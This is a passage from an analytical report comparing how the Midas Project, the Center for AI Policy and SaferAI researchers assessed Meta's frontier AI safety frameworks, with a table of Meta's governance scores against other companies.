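Assessors disagreed about whether Meta had fulfilled its Seoul commitments, mainly because they applied different standards. They agreed more about the content of the 2025 framework, especially its loosely worded risk thresholds. In the most detailed assessment of internal accountability, Meta scored 15% for governance, its lowest mark in any area.

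### The Seoul Tracker

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Tracker. Tyler Johnston, its executive director, launched the tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the companies' frameworks were due. Nine days later the group announced that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

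*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, breaks down the tracker's results further. Six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Meta was probably one of the four, since it had published a framework on time, but neither source identifies its group.

The letter grades reflect more than compliance, since none of the six companies that fulfilled every component got an A. Johnston described the tracker as a view of how good the commitments were on paper and, where there was evidence, in practice. Johnston also told readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take".

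The Midas Project described the Seoul commitments as a promise to adopt "red line" policies, under which a company tests for severe risks and decides in advance what level is unacceptable. That description matches the earlier commitments more closely than Commitment VI. The group's announcement gave no letter grade for Meta and no separate finding on internal accountability, so its verdict isn't evidence that Meta failed to assign roles. The group may have marked Meta down for its thresholds instead, because it found vague and incomplete thresholds at every company.

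Johnston did object to one phrase that bears on accountability. In the 2025 framework, Meta promised to restrict access to its most dangerous models to a few experts and to protect the models against theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston read the second condition as a promise to protect the models only when it suited Meta, and asked whether a policy with such a disclaimer fulfils a commitment at all. Some condition is reasonable, because no company can promise security at unlimited cost. But somebody at Meta would have to decide when protection had become too expensive, and Meta named no officer to do it.

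Johnston intended to keep updating the tracker as companies changed their policies. The February 2025 results apply only to the first version of Meta's framework.

### A kinder verdict on the same document

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, commended Meta for fulfilling its commitments. It wrote this in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) on 6 February, three days after Meta published the framework.

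The two verdicts are compatible. Meta published a framework by the deadline, as it had promised, but the Midas Project required companies to satisfy every component of the promise. A company that published on time but left one of its thresholds undefined would fail the Midas Project's test.

The Center for AI Policy was much less impressed by the content. It criticised Meta for considering only deliberate misuse when experts expected AI agents to become a major trend. Meta has since added loss of control to the risks it assesses. The group also found the phrase "uniquely enable" unclear, asking whether it would still apply to Meta's model if a rival's model, or a few human experts, could already guide someone through making a weapon.

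The group also complained that a model crossed a threshold only if it had all the capabilities a threat requires, so a model that helped with only one important step would escape safeguards. This fairly describes the critical level but is too harsh on the framework as a whole, because Meta could place a model at the high level, and withhold it, for significant help with part of the route to a catastrophe.

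The group argued that nothing in the United States obliged Meta to keep its promises, and that the prospect of profit and prestige would tempt the company to release models too early. It wanted binding, independent safety evaluations. It did not examine who at Meta approves a release.

### Sixty-five criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined governance much more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They graded Meta's 2025 framework, so their scores do not reflect the two officers whose titles Meta published in April 2026.

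They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. A bare acknowledgement earned 10%, and a structured approach with important gaps earned 50%. Firm promises earned more than discretionary ones, so a company that "will" hire an outside auditor would score higher than one that "may" consult outside experts. One researcher made the first assessment of governance, and two others checked every score for consistency between companies.

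The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Meta scored 21% overall, the fourth-highest result and slightly above the median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%. Meta scored highest on risk modelling, at 41%, because it published specific threat scenarios. On risk analysis it was one point behind OpenAI, the leader.

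Governance was Meta's weakest area. Meta scored 15%, which put it ninth of the twelve companies and below the median of 20%. The table shows the scores Stelling and colleagues gave for each part of governance. Meta's audit score and the medians for each part are calculated from their figures.

| Part of governance | Weight | Meta | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 30% | 29% | 54% (G42) |
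| Advice and challenge | 20% | 21% | 14% | 48% (OpenAI) |
| Audit | 20% | 5% | 11% | 58% (G42) |
| Oversight | 20% | 0% | 3% | 50% (Anthropic) |
| Culture | 10% | 3% | 19% | 63% (Anthropic) |
| Transparency | 5% | 33% | 37% | 72% (Anthropic and G42) |

Meta was about average at describing how it makes decisions and above average on advice and challenge. It fell furthest behind on the parts about checking those decisions afterwards or reporting a problem.

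Meta's average score for decision-making combines a high score for its approval protocol with low scores for saying who is responsible. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for its protocol for deciding whether a model may go ahead, tying it with five other companies for the highest score. They gave it only 10% for identifying who is responsible for each risk, and 25% for having a risk committee, based on its unnamed "leadership team". Meta also got 10% for its procedures for responding to incidents.

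On advice and challenge, Meta scored 50% for tracking risks. It scored 25% for having people who can challenge management, because it involved outside experts "where relevant" but described no standing group with that job. It scored 0% for having an executive risk officer or a central risk team.

Meta's 5% for audit combines 0% for internal audit with 10% for external audit. It got 10% for external audit because it mentioned outside expertise but didn't promise an independent audit. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Amazon, got the same 0% for internal audit. Meta also scored nothing for oversight by a board committee or by another body outside management.

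On culture, Meta got 10% for stating that it aimed to release models responsibly, but it did not explain how it would manage the risks. It scored nothing for risk training and similar practices, or for procedures that let staff report breaches. It scored better on transparency, mainly for listing the risks it covers and planning to publish model documentation.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 75% on governance, five times Meta's score, if it copied the best existing provision on every governance criterion. They suggested that governance is easier to improve than risk analysis, because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long used risk committees and internal audit, while good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. That makes it harder to excuse Meta's low governance score on the grounds that the science is immature.

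### How much the scores can prove

All these assessors worked from what Meta had published, without access to launch reviews or their minutes. Meta would still have scored 0% for board oversight even if its directors had discussed dangerous capabilities every month, because its framework didn't mention such discussions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate companies with strong internal practices and little documentation, and overrate companies that write good policies and ignore them. They cite xAI as an example of poor follow-through because it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

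Their scores are therefore better evidence on Commitment VII, which promises transparency, than on Commitment VI, under which Meta could assign roles without announcing them. The researchers marked silence so harshly because they chose practices that they think companies should document publicly, so that outsiders can later check whether a company kept its promises.

Documentation now also matters legally. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator can more easily show that a named officer failed to sign a required assessment than that an unnamed team failed to hold a discussion that "might" take place.

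The scores also involve judgement. The researchers checked whether a company described a process but did not assess how good it was, and they concede that reasonable people could score the same passage differently. SaferAI also disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, which got the highest marks for decision-making and audit. This is a reason for caution in using G42 as the standard for Meta. G42 may also find it easier to make ambitious promises because its models are further from the frontier, an explanation the researchers raise for companies of this kind.

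Other rankings put Meta lower. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies, gave it 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also rated Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. They explain the difference by saying that they assessed only frameworks, where Meta made more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release. The other two rankings also considered evidence such as safety research and model cards. Meta's respectable overall score from Stelling and colleagues therefore reflects a fairly specific framework more than a strong record of safety work.

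The 2026 framework would probably do better under the same criteria. Meta now has titled officers, gives the board a limited role and plans a protocol for anonymous reports of breaches. The framework would also gain on transparency, because the researchers give credit to companies that refer to the "Lines of Defense" model. It would probably gain less on the criterion for an executive risk officer, who should run the risk process without owning the risk. The Chief AI Officer clearly doesn't qualify, and the Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer.

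### How other companies assign the decision

Several companies were already more specific than Meta when Stelling and colleagues compared them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. At OpenAI, company leadership decided with advice from a Safety Advisory Group, but a board committee could review the decision and the board could reverse it. G42 listed the four posts on its Frontier AI Governance Board, including its general counsel and head of technology risk. Naver gave the final decision to its board or the board's risk management committee. Amazon required evaluators to report any model that crossed a critical threshold to the senior vice-president for the team developing it, the chief security officer and legal counsel.

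Publishing a job title did not by itself create an independent check. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's officer was supposed to make risk decisions or challenge them, and the role of Meta's Director is unclear in the same way. OpenAI's leaders could decide without consulting their advisory group. The clearest contrast with Meta is that OpenAI's board could overturn a decision, while neither version of Meta's framework describes such a power for its board.

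In 2026, Meta included the Chief AI Officer among the recipients of every breach report, which left open how to handle reports about that officer. Anthropic also had a better answer to this problem. Under its May 2025 policy, the version the researchers graded, staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic committed to providing a way to escalate reports about that officer's own conduct to members of the board. Meta could adopt the same rule without changing who approves its models.

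Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from Meta. An earlier version of its framework named three councils involved in governance, including its AGI Safety Council. The next version replaced their names with an "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for advice and challenge. The councils may have kept meeting as before, but outsiders could no longer tell from the framework which body was responsible.
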